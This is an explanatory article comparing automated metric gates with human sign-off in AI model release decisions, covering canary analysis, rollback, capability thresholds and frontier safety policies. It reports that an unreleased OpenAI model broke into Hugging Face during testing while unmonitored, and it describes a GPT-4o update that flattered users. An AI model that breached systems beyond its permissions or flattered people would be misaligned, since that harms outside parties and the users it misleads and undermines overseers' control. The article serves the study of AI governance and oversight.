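# Automated metric gates versus human sign-off in model release decisions

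## What a release gate and a sign-off are

A model release decision determines whether a new version of an AI model goes into use. Some organisations use an automated gate, a program that decides by comparing the version's test scores with fixed thresholds. Others require sign-off, in which named people review the evidence and decide. Teams that practise machine-learning operations (MLOps), the engineering work of running prediction models in live products, tend to use gates. Under their safety policies, frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, leave the decision to people. Most processes combine the two, and people disagree about how much each should decide alone.

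The *candidate model* is the version being considered for release. A *gate* is a check that the candidate must pass before it can go further. Gates usually compare a measured quantity, the *gate metric*, with a *threshold*, the value at which the outcome changes. The gate metric can be accuracy, for example, or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. *Promotion* moves a candidate to the next stage and finally into use. *Sign-off* is approval that a named person or body must give before the release can happen. An *override* is a human decision that goes against the outcome of a gate.

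A bank might use a fraud classifier, a model that estimates how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent. Criminals change their methods, so the bank retrains the model every week on recent payments. This is an ordinary schedule; Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating such systems, lists daily, weekly and monthly retraining. Each week, the bank has to choose between the new candidate and the model already running. Its gate might require the candidate to catch at least 80% of a set of known frauds, to flag no more than 1% of honest payments, and to do no worse than the current model on either measure.

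A company that develops frontier language models, by contrast, makes such a decision a few times a year. The candidate model can write software, discuss a user's illness and look for security holes, and no single metric covers all of that. The release may also happen in stages. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations first, with ChatGPT's paying subscribers and outside developers due to follow within days.

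Releasing in stages lets an organisation watch the candidate in real use before committing to it. In a *canary release*, the organisation sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares the results with those of the old one before expanding the release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large online services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of traffic keeps the overall error rate to 1% instead of 20%, which is so small that engineers have to plot the two versions separately to see it. If the new version does worse, the organisation usually returns to the previous one, which is called a *rollback*.

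### Four arrangements

At one extreme, a candidate model goes into use if it meets the gate's thresholds and stays out of use if it does not, without anyone having to approve either outcome. TensorFlow Extended, an open-source toolkit for machine-learning pipelines, has such a gate built in. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a component that scores the candidate and the current model on the same data and marks the candidate as "blessed" if it meets criteria that the developers have set. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes another that uses this mark to determine whether to deploy the candidate. The sample code requires an accuracy of at least 0.5 and lets accuracy fall at most 0.0000000001 below the current model's, which is effectively no drop. People choose the metric, the test data and the thresholds, but they do so before there is a candidate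 to look at, and the process has no later step that calls for their judgement.

In a more cautious arrangement, a failing score stops the candidate, and a person decides whether to release a candidate that passes. The bank could run its fraud test automatically each week and have its head of fraud risk sign off on whatever passes. The head of fraud risk could override a pass by rejecting the candidate, but could not override a failure.

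In software, human sign-off differs very little from full automation. Amazon's machine-learning service, SageMaker AI, attaches an approval status to each model version. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, either a person or an automatic test of the metrics can change that status, and changing it to "Approved" can start deployment. The status can also be changed from "Rejected" to "Approved", so someone with the right access can release a model that failed a test. Whether a gate blocks a release therefore depends on who has permission to change the status.

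In a looser arrangement, people know when a candidate model has crossed a threshold, but the score doesn't bind their decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, is an example. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results alongside other evidence, such as doubts about a test's soundness, and can ask for deeper study. It then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject. Overrides can run in both directions, but only in a loose sense of the word, because the score is advisory.

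Finally, people may decide without fixed thresholds. They still run tests, often many, but nobody has specified beforehand which result would decide the release, so there is no set outcome to override. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes dangerous levels of ability in words and states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has reached them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

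Organisations mix these arrangements, sometimes within a single release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company had to withdraw, describes its review process at the time. Some safety tests, mostly on direct harm by malicious users, could block a launch, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of users tried it in a live comparison. People then weighed the results and decided whether to launch.

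Teams can also divide decisions between gates and people by type of change. At the most automated of Google Cloud's three levels, the pipeline retrains and serves new models automatically, but engineers still manually deploy a new version of the pipeline to production after several successful runs in a pre-production environment. Under this arrangement, the bank would let the gate decide on the weekly candidate and require human approval for changes to the pipeline that trains and tests it.

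### False passes, false blocks and what a release can undo

A release process can make a *false pass*, releasing a candidate it should have stopped, or a *false block*, stopping a candidate it should have released. Moving the threshold makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. Google says of canary releases that an overly strict definition of acceptable behaviour rejects good versions, while a loose one lets bad versions through. To reduce both kinds of mistake, an organisation needs a better measurement.

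Where the line belongs depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability *p* that the candidate is bad, and write *P* for the cost of a false pass and *B* for the cost of a false block. Releasing the candidate carries an expected loss of *p* × *P*; stopping it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Release is the cheaper choice only when

*p* < *B* / (*P* + *B*).

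If a false pass and a false block are equally harmful, any candidate that is more likely good than bad should be released. If a false pass is nine times as harmful, the highest acceptable chance that a candidate is bad falls to 10%, and at ninety-nine times it falls to 1%. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody has calculated it.

Reversibility affects *P*, the cost of a false pass. When an organisation can roll a model back, that cost is roughly the damage per hour at full traffic, times the share of traffic exposed, times the hours until the old version is restored. Suppose a bad fraud classifier would let through an extra $10,000 of fraud an hour. Leaving it in place for a week would cost $1.68 million. If a canary release exposes 5% of payments and the bank withdraws the candidate after six hours, the cost is $3,000. A false block leaves the bank with last week's model for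 another week, which also costs money if criminals have changed their methods. With numbers like these, a fairly permissive gate can make sense. But this depends on the damage showing up quickly, and a customer may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks.

Rollback can be slow, even for a model that runs entirely on the company's own servers. In SageMaker's standard templates, changing a model's status from "Approved" to "Rejected" redeploys the latest approved version. OpenAI needed more than a status change to withdraw its 2025 ChatGPT update, a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company finished rolling it out on a Friday, softened its behaviour with new instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. Rollback stops further exposure, but it does not return stolen money or take back advice that somebody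 has already acted on.

Some releases can't be rolled back. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users send requests to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and keep the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight release for further safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI released the models the next month, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that attackers could retrain them for harmful ends and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

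That changed what the company had to test as well as how sure it had to be. The larger model, as built, stayed below the indicative thresholds. OpenAI then retrained it, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the level that would have called for stronger safeguards. A developer that hosts its model can leave part of the question of how dangerous an attacker could make it to monitoring after release, but a developer that publishes the weights has to answer it beforehand, because it can't recall them if the model passed wrongly.

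### Thresholds that run in opposite directions

The bank's gate is a quality gate, which requires the candidate to show that it is good enough. Frontier companies also use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, so a high score is a cause for concern. These levels are usually defined in words. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without human help.

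A test that fails to draw out what a model can do therefore has opposite effects at a quality gate and a capability threshold. Suppose the test software garbles some of the questions, or the testers give the model too little time or the wrong tools. At a quality gate, the low score will probably block a model that should have passed, which gives the team that built it a strong reason to find the fault. At a capability threshold, the same fault makes a dangerous model look harmless. The developer then releases it without the safeguards it needed, and there is no blocked release to prompt an investigation.

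The important distinction between gates is whether a lack of effort by the testers makes release more or less likely, and a gate's wording can hide this. A minimum refusal rate is easier to meet when testers make only weak attempts to get the model to misbehave, even though it looks like a quality gate because the model needs a high score to pass.

OpenAI tries to correct for this in its framework. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it.

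The burden of proof therefore shifts. The bank has to show that its candidate is good enough to release, whereas a company worried about a capability threshold has to ask whether it can rule the danger out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later the company released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections, so crossing the threshold led to stricter conditions for release rather than a ban.

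It becomes harder to rule out a danger as models improve. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. A fixed threshold gives little help in deciding whether to release such a model, and a committee may not have much more evidence to go on.

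Supporters of automatic gates and supporters of human sign-off can accept all of this and still disagree about who should decide. They differ on how far a score near the threshold can be trusted, whether a metric keeps measuring the same thing once releases depend on it, and whether people make better decisions when they depart from the rule than they would by following it.

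## The case for letting the metrics decide

The case for automatic gates comes mostly from companies that change their systems too often for people to review every change. TensorFlow Extended (TFX), the toolkit whose gate marks acceptable models as "blessed", began inside Google in 2017. TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020) reports that thousands of people at Google's parent company, Alphabet, were using TFX by 2020, and that it powered hundreds of products.

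### From new data to live traffic

Suppose the bank automates the whole weekly release of its fraud classifier. Every Monday, a scheduled pipeline starts by checking the new payment data. Google Cloud distinguishes between data in the wrong form and data whose values have shifted. If the form is wrong, perhaps because the column for the shop's country is missing, the pipeline should stop so that the data team can investigate. If only the values have shifted, perhaps because customers now buy more online, the bank has a reason to go ahead and retrain the classifier.

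The pipeline then trains a candidate and scores it on held-out data, which are payments not used in the training. It scores the current model on the same data and compares the two, first overall and then on subgroups, since a model can improve on average while getting worse for customers in one region. It also checks that the candidate runs on the bank's servers and answers requests in the expected format. A candidate that passes goes into the *model registry*, a catalogue of model versions.

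Next, the bank tests the candidate on live traffic. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist for machine-learning teams, lists several ways to do this besides a canary release. In a *shadow deployment*, both models score every payment, but the bank acts only on the current model's scores. In an *A/B test*, the models serve different customers and the bank compares the results. AWS also expects a team to have written instructions for promoting a model and for undoing the promotion. If the new model performs badly, the bank can return to last week's version, use a simple rule such as flagging large payments from new devices, or deploy the next model if it is ready.

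Google Cloud grades teams by how much of this process they automate. At level 0, which it describes as the most common, data scientists do every step by hand and release a new version only a couple of times a year. Level 1 automates the path from new data to a new model in use. Level 2 also automates building and testing the pipeline itself, which helps teams that often try new modelling ideas. Google Cloud's guide applies mainly to predictive models like the bank's.

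### The rule for blessing a model

TFX's gate combines two kinds of threshold, which TensorFlow's *model validations* defines. A *value threshold* puts a limit on the candidate's own score. A *change threshold* compares the candidate's score, *v*<sub>c</sub>, with the score of a baseline model, *v*<sub>b</sub>. For a metric such as accuracy, where higher is better, the rule in TensorFlow's sample code is

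*v*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *L* and *v*<sub>c</sub> − *v*<sub>b</sub> ≥ −0.0000000001,

where *L* is the lowest acceptable score. A tie with the baseline passes. In a tutorial on classifying penguins by species, TensorFlow (2021) sets *L* at 0.6 and uses the latest blessed model as the baseline. On the first run there is no blessed model, so the gate ignores the change threshold and the candidate only has to reach 0.6.

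The bank could apply the same rule to its own metrics. Suppose it tests both models on 10,000 known frauds, 500 of them in payments made abroad, and on a large set of legitimate payments.

| Metric | Current model | Candidate | Value threshold | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, all payments | 84.60% | 84.71% | at least 80% | +0.11 points | Pass |
| Honest payments flagged | 0.94% | 0.90% | at most 1% | −0.04 points | Pass |
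| Frauds caught, payments abroad | 82.0% | 70.0% | at least 80% | −12.0 points | Fail |

The candidate catches 8,471 frauds overall, and the current model catches 8,460. If the candidate had caught 8,459, one fewer than the current model, it would have failed the first metric. But the candidate misses 60 more of the frauds committed abroad than the current model does. The overall total doesn't show this because the candidate catches slightly more of the other 9,500.

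The gate blocks this candidate only if the bank has set a threshold for payments abroad. TensorFlow's penguin tutorial, for example, calculates accuracy for each species but applies its thresholds only to the dataset as a whole, so a candidate that got much worse at recognising one species could still pass.

The two thresholds guard against different failures. With only a value threshold, the bank could replace a model that catches 84% of frauds with one that catches 81%. If it used only a change threshold, the standard could fall as criminals adapt, because each new candidate would only have to match a model that was itself getting worse. But using both can leave the worse model running. If the current model has fallen to 76% and the candidate catches 79%, the gate blocks the candidate, and the bank needs a person to step in or a prepared fallback.

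A team can also require an improvement. In an example from MLflow, another open-source toolkit, the candidate must reach an accuracy of 0.8 and beat the current model by at least 0.05. That margin might suit a model that is expensive to replace, but it would block almost every candidate from a team that retrains weekly to keep up with new data.

### Comparing versions on live traffic

In 2018 Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source tool that automatically judges whether a candidate running as a canary is doing worse than the old version. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a typical set-up that sends perhaps 1% of traffic to the canary. Kayenta compares the canary with a newly started copy of the old version, called the baseline, because servers that have been running for weeks may behave differently from servers that have just started. A Netflix example in slides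 by Sanden (2015) splits 100 servers into 88 for ordinary production, six for the canary and six for the baseline.

The team chooses the metrics, such as error rate, response time and memory use. Kayenta plugs into the release tool Spinnaker, whose documentation describes the default judge in *How canary judgment works*. The judge runs a Mann-Whitney U test on each metric. In effect, the test compares every reading from the canary with every reading from the baseline and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the two versions behave alike, that should happen about half the time. The test uses only the order of the readings, so they don't have to follow a bell curve.

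The judge flags a metric only if a 98% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely outside a band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction. If the canary appears to be 60 milliseconds slower, for example, the band runs from −15 to 15 milliseconds. An interval from 20 to 100 milliseconds would count as a slowdown, but one from 5 to 115 would not because it overlaps the band. Teams can also set a minimum size for the change. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, above the team's limit of 20%, but the metric passes because the readings vary too much to establish a difference.

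A canary therefore passes unless there is clear evidence that it is worse, so one that receives very little traffic may pass only because the test had too little data to detect the fault. TFX's sample rule is also an automatic gate, but it puts the burden of proof on the candidate. It makes no allowance for chance and can block a candidate over a single missed fraud.

Kayenta then turns the results into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose the bank gives 70% of the weight to five error metrics and 30% to four resource-use metrics. If four of the error metrics and three of the resource metrics pass, the groups score 80 and 75, and the total is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 75 = 78.5. If the bank promotes at 90 or above and rolls back below 75, a score of 78.5 is "marginal" and Kayenta can refer the decision to a person.

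An average like this lets good results on memory use make up for a rise in errors. To prevent that, a team can mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero. Google's internal system instead fails a release if any single check fails, according to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018). The system returns only pass or fail, without a confidence score, so that release tools don't each apply their own cut-off.

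### Why hold every candidate to a fixed rule

Google's service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. If people spent five minutes on each change, 200,000 a day would occupy about 2,000 people full-time. Far smaller operations run into the same limit. Kaul and Phillips quote Tom Feiner, an engineer at the navigation company Waze who looked after more than 1,000 release pipelines, as saying that human intervention in canary analysis could be "a huge blocker". Rapoport reported in 2014 that automated canary analysis had helped Netflix's most critical application go from two releases a month to one a day while becoming more available to customers.

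Frequent releases can also be safer. Google points out that they contain fewer changes each, which makes a faulty release easier to roll back, and that fixes reach users sooner. But this argument weakens as releases become rarer. The bank could spare someone for an hour each week to look at one fraud model, and a frontier company that launches a few models a year can spend weeks on each decision.

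The second argument is that a rule treats every candidate alike. Kaul and Phillips argue that when engineers judge a canary by looking at graphs, they find it hard to tell real problems from noise, and their biases affect the result. Two engineers may also disagree about the same graph, or one engineer may be stricter on some days than on others. A program given the same data and settings produces the same result each time. It will also repeat a mistake, but a team that finds the mistake can correct it for all later releases.

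An automatic gate also leaves a record. In Google Cloud's design, each run of the pipeline stores the versions and settings used, the test scores, and a pointer to the previous model in case of a rollback. When a candidate fails, TFX records which metric failed, the threshold, and the observed value. An auditor can check a decision against that record a year later, which is difficult when the decision was made in a meeting. The record doesn't include the bank's reason for choosing 80%, so somebody still has to write that down.

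The argument that matters most for high-stakes releases is that a threshold commits people to a standard before they want a particular answer. Suppose a bank's fraud team decides in the spring, when it has no model to defend, that a model must catch at least 80% of frauds to be released. The team then spends three months on a new kind of model, and its manager tells the board to expect a launch on Monday. The model catches 79.6%. In a meeting, someone will probably say that this is practically 80%, that the test set contains some odd cases, and that next month's version will do better. All of that may be true, but nobody would have looked for odd cases if the model had scored 80.4%, so the discussion can only favor release.

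This commitment is weak if the team can easily change the threshold. Google points out that automation is generally written as code, so changes to it go through peer review and version control. Lowering the threshold then requires a colleague's agreement and leaves a record.

Repeated attempts are harder to control. TensorFlow's tutorial warns that training twice on the same data with the same settings can produce slightly different models, and that the second may fail where the first passed. The reverse can also happen, so a team could keep retraining until a model passes. Similarly, Google's canary service learns what is normal for each system, so it eventually stops flagging a dangerous release if engineers keep retrying it. A rule fixed in advance therefore has to specify both the score required and the number of attempts allowed.

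### Where people stay in the pipeline

Even at Google Cloud's level 2, people analyse the data and the model by hand. Under AWS's checklist, a person promotes the new model after a shadow deployment, but promotion can be automatic after an A/B test. This difference is reasonable because customers in an A/B test act on both models' answers, so the bank can compare what happened. In a shadow deployment, nobody acts on the new model's answers, so when the two models disagree about a payment, someone may have to work out which was right.

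Amazon's SageMaker registry can keep a new model marked "PendingManualApproval" until a person approves it. *Build an Amazon SageMaker Model Registry approval and promotion workflow*, by Pabbisetty and Mathaiyan, describes how the pharmaceutical company Merck used this feature. When a data scientist registers a model, the system emails an approver, who must belong to an authorised group and log in before deciding. The first approval only lets the model into the development environment. After the model has run there, the approver receives its results and decides whether to promote it to the next of three further stages, the last of which is production. The system keeps the full history.

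Merck's workflow automates nearly everything except the decision to promote a model. Someone must explicitly agree before a data scientist's model moves on, so each promotion has an accountable person. MLSysBook's *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter, notes that regulated fields need auditable records of where a model came from and how it works. An automatic gate can supply much of that record, but not a person who answers for the decision.

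People also know what a change was for. Davidovič and Beyer give the example of a new version that takes twice as long to handle each request but does a significantly better job. Their service would flag the delay as an anomaly in every location where the release went out, and the engineer in charge would have to deal with each alert. Comparing a new version with the old one works best when the team expects them to behave alike, as with a routine retraining. When the team has deliberately changed the model's behaviour, a large difference may be what it wanted.

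### Failures that nobody thought to test for

Critics object that a gate can check only what someone thought to measure. The bank's candidate in the table would have passed if nobody had thought to check payments abroad. Supporters accept this, and Google itself says tests probably don't cover every scenario. But supporters reply that a gate can improve after each failure, and that a canary release keeps the first failure small.

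Google's canary team routinely followed the first part of that reply. It read the company's reports on large outages, looked for ones that the service could have prevented but hadn't, and usually added the missing feature. The bank could do the same by adding a threshold for payments abroad after its first bad week, and the new test would apply to every later candidate. A team can also test the gate itself. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* recommends running it on a known good version and a known bad one, breaking the software on purpose if necessary, to check that it passes the first and fails the second.

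But a team can't add a new metric to the canary after every incident. Google suggests perhaps a dozen at most, because each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour and a noisy one may lead engineers to ignore the process or switch it off. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good metrics work much better than many weak ones, and good ones are surprisingly rare. They also report incidents in which engineers disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version, which they attribute largely to mistrust of complex automation. A team therefore has to choose which lessons from incidents go into the canary and which go into tests that run before release.

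Davidovič and Beyer estimate that their service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and report that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them. These are the builders' own figures, and the groups that adopted the service may have been more careful to begin with. The team considered deliberately ignoring some failed checks to measure the effect, but expected no clear signal because so many other things determine how bad an outage becomes. The evidence for automatic canary analysis in large software services is good, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from taking the decision away from people.

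It also concerns faults that show up quickly in the metrics of a running service, such as crashes and slow responses. But a bank's fraud model that has started to miss a new kind of theft still answers as fast as before and returns no errors, which MLSysBook describes as silent failure. The bank can watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in the share of payments flagged, but by the time customers report the thefts, the canary has probably passed and the model is handling every payment.

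Adding a test after each failure works well when the first failure does little damage and is easy to see, as is usually the case with a bad canary release at the bank. It helps much less when the developer can't withdraw the faulty model.

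## The case for letting people decide

Frontier AI companies leave the release decision to people, because no single metric covers what their models can do and a rollback may not undo the harm. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in the GovAI blog post *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Staff at these companies use test scores as evidence in an argument that somebody has to find convincing.

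### Who decides, and on what evidence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, centres on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, describing how the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the criticism, and then decide.

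The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees with a role in choosing the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by *marginal risk*, the argument that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. For example, if three rivals sell a model that can find the same security holes, holding back a fourth protects few people. Every company can make this argument by pointing to the others, so it makes sense to require extra approval when a decision depends on it.

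Not every release comes with a risk report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Otherwise, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments on the basis of the company's existing assessments. The review a routine upgrade receives therefore depends largely on Anthropic's own judgment of whether the model differs enough from earlier ones to need a separate analysis.

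At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new laws, explains how staff get from test scores to a decision. Some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score shows only that the model may have it. Staff then gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour, and reach what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

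If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further protections reduce that risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons. A reviewer can use that record to tell when to reopen the decision, which is hard to do from a list of passing scores.

Google DeepMind gives committees a similar role in deciding how to respond to test results. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the company's rule for "alert thresholds", which are test results that warn of a dangerous ability. When a model reaches one, the company must plan a response, and a body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council must review and approve the plan.

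OpenAI is also revising its procedure. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) called the change a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wants the new framework to cover training as well as release, because a model can now do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

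OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its Preparedness Framework. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to set out these practices. The company's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, and OpenAI judged Astra under the 2025 version.

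### How Anthropic moved from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's policy began much closer to a gate. The 2023 version defined levels of dangerous ability and matched each to a set of protections, which the company called AI Safety Levels. Staff had to test for these abilities every three months and leave a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate protections, and most readers took that to mean the company would pause if the protections weren't ready.

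One threshold in Anthropic's policy would have automatically triggered stricter protections for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that calls for more testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first described, needed the stricter protections. If a model had reached the threshold a year earlier, the policy could have blocked its release unnecessarily.

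The same revision dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance. Anthropic argued that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the specified tests of autonomy with ones it thought were better. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

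The late tests support that conclusion, since the extra three days went into improving them. The missing techniques don't support it, because more flexible rules would make it easier for staff to leave them out again.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around "strong arguments". These resemble a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a model that could help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic says a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. The developer would probably have to show that users can't reliably get around the model's restrictions and that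 an opportunistic thief couldn't steal the weights, but nobody specifies which test would settle either point.

These arguments are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of them alone. It reasons that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will also delay its own until it can make a strong argument for safety.

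Anthropic says it can't yet specify the deciding evaluations in advance, and its attempts to define automated AI research show why. The February version described a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either progress in AI or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified progress in AI. In July it revised the wording again to exclude cases where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving overall progress unchanged.

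The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of AI grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. A program could check whether growth had reached 81 times, but staff would still have to judge whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might also have hired more people or bought more chips.

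### What people can weigh that a gate can't

Tests tend to fall behind the models they measure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A fixed test would have given a clearer result, but perhaps only by measuring something easier. For harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run an influence campaign, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often more useful than any test before it. A gate has nothing to measure in that case, but a committee can judge whether the planned monitoring is good enough.

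People can also choose what evidence to collect next. When a test result is unclear, an automated gate has to pass the candidate, block it or hand it to someone, while a committee can commission a harder test, consult a biologist or wait a week. In August, OpenAI combined Astra's test results with expert assessments before saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. This advantage is smaller when nobody knows how to get better evidence, and a committee that guesses may do no better than a rule.

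Frontier releases also differ in what they offer. Under the earlier rule, *p* < *B* / (*P* + *B*), the acceptable chance that a candidate is bad depends on the harm done by a false pass, *P*, and by a false block, *B*. Setting a fixed threshold means assuming that both stay roughly the same across candidates. That is reasonable for a bank's weekly fraud model, but a new frontier model might help defenders repair security holes that earlier models couldn't find, which would raise *B*.

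Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm and blocking a safe one would do one unit. The company should release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1/51, or about 2%. If the model would be so useful to defenders that blocking a safe one would do five units of harm, the limit rises to 5/55, or about 9%. If rivals have also released similar models, so that releasing a dangerous one would add only 20 units of harm, the limit rises to 5/25, or 20%. The limit is now about ten times what it was, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

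A person would be wrong to ignore these changes. But the benefits and the comparison with rivals are also the figures that someone who wants to launch can most easily adjust, while a program applying last year's threshold can't adjust them. Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve a decision that relies on marginal risk, which covers the comparison with rivals, but no similar requirement covers the benefits.

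People may also notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI launched a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Anthropic tries to help employees raise such doubts with the people in charge. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

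But people overlook things too. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The company still relies on judgement for release decisions, but it chose a fixed rule for monitoring so that nobody has to predict which models are dangerous.

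Supporters of sign-off also care about who answers for a mistake. If a dangerous model passes an automatic gate, responsibility may be spread among the people who chose the metric, wrote the test and set the threshold, perhaps months apart. At Anthropic, two office-holders make the decision, and the board and the trust receive it with the internal criticism. If the decision turns out badly, the board can ask what those two knew and why they went ahead. This works only if the board is willing to act on the answer. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it decided well.

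### The company as its own judge

Critics of this system object that the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from the published reports, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level, which they think would increase accountability with fairly little effort.

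Outside review could help more, but Anthropic has to obtain it only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't assess the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they will normally be commenting on a decision the chief executive has already made. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet. It hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report.

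A company can also reorganise the staff who provide the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A gate also needs people to maintain it, but it keeps blocking bad candidates for a while after they leave, whereas an advisory group without experts to advise it becomes a formality much sooner.

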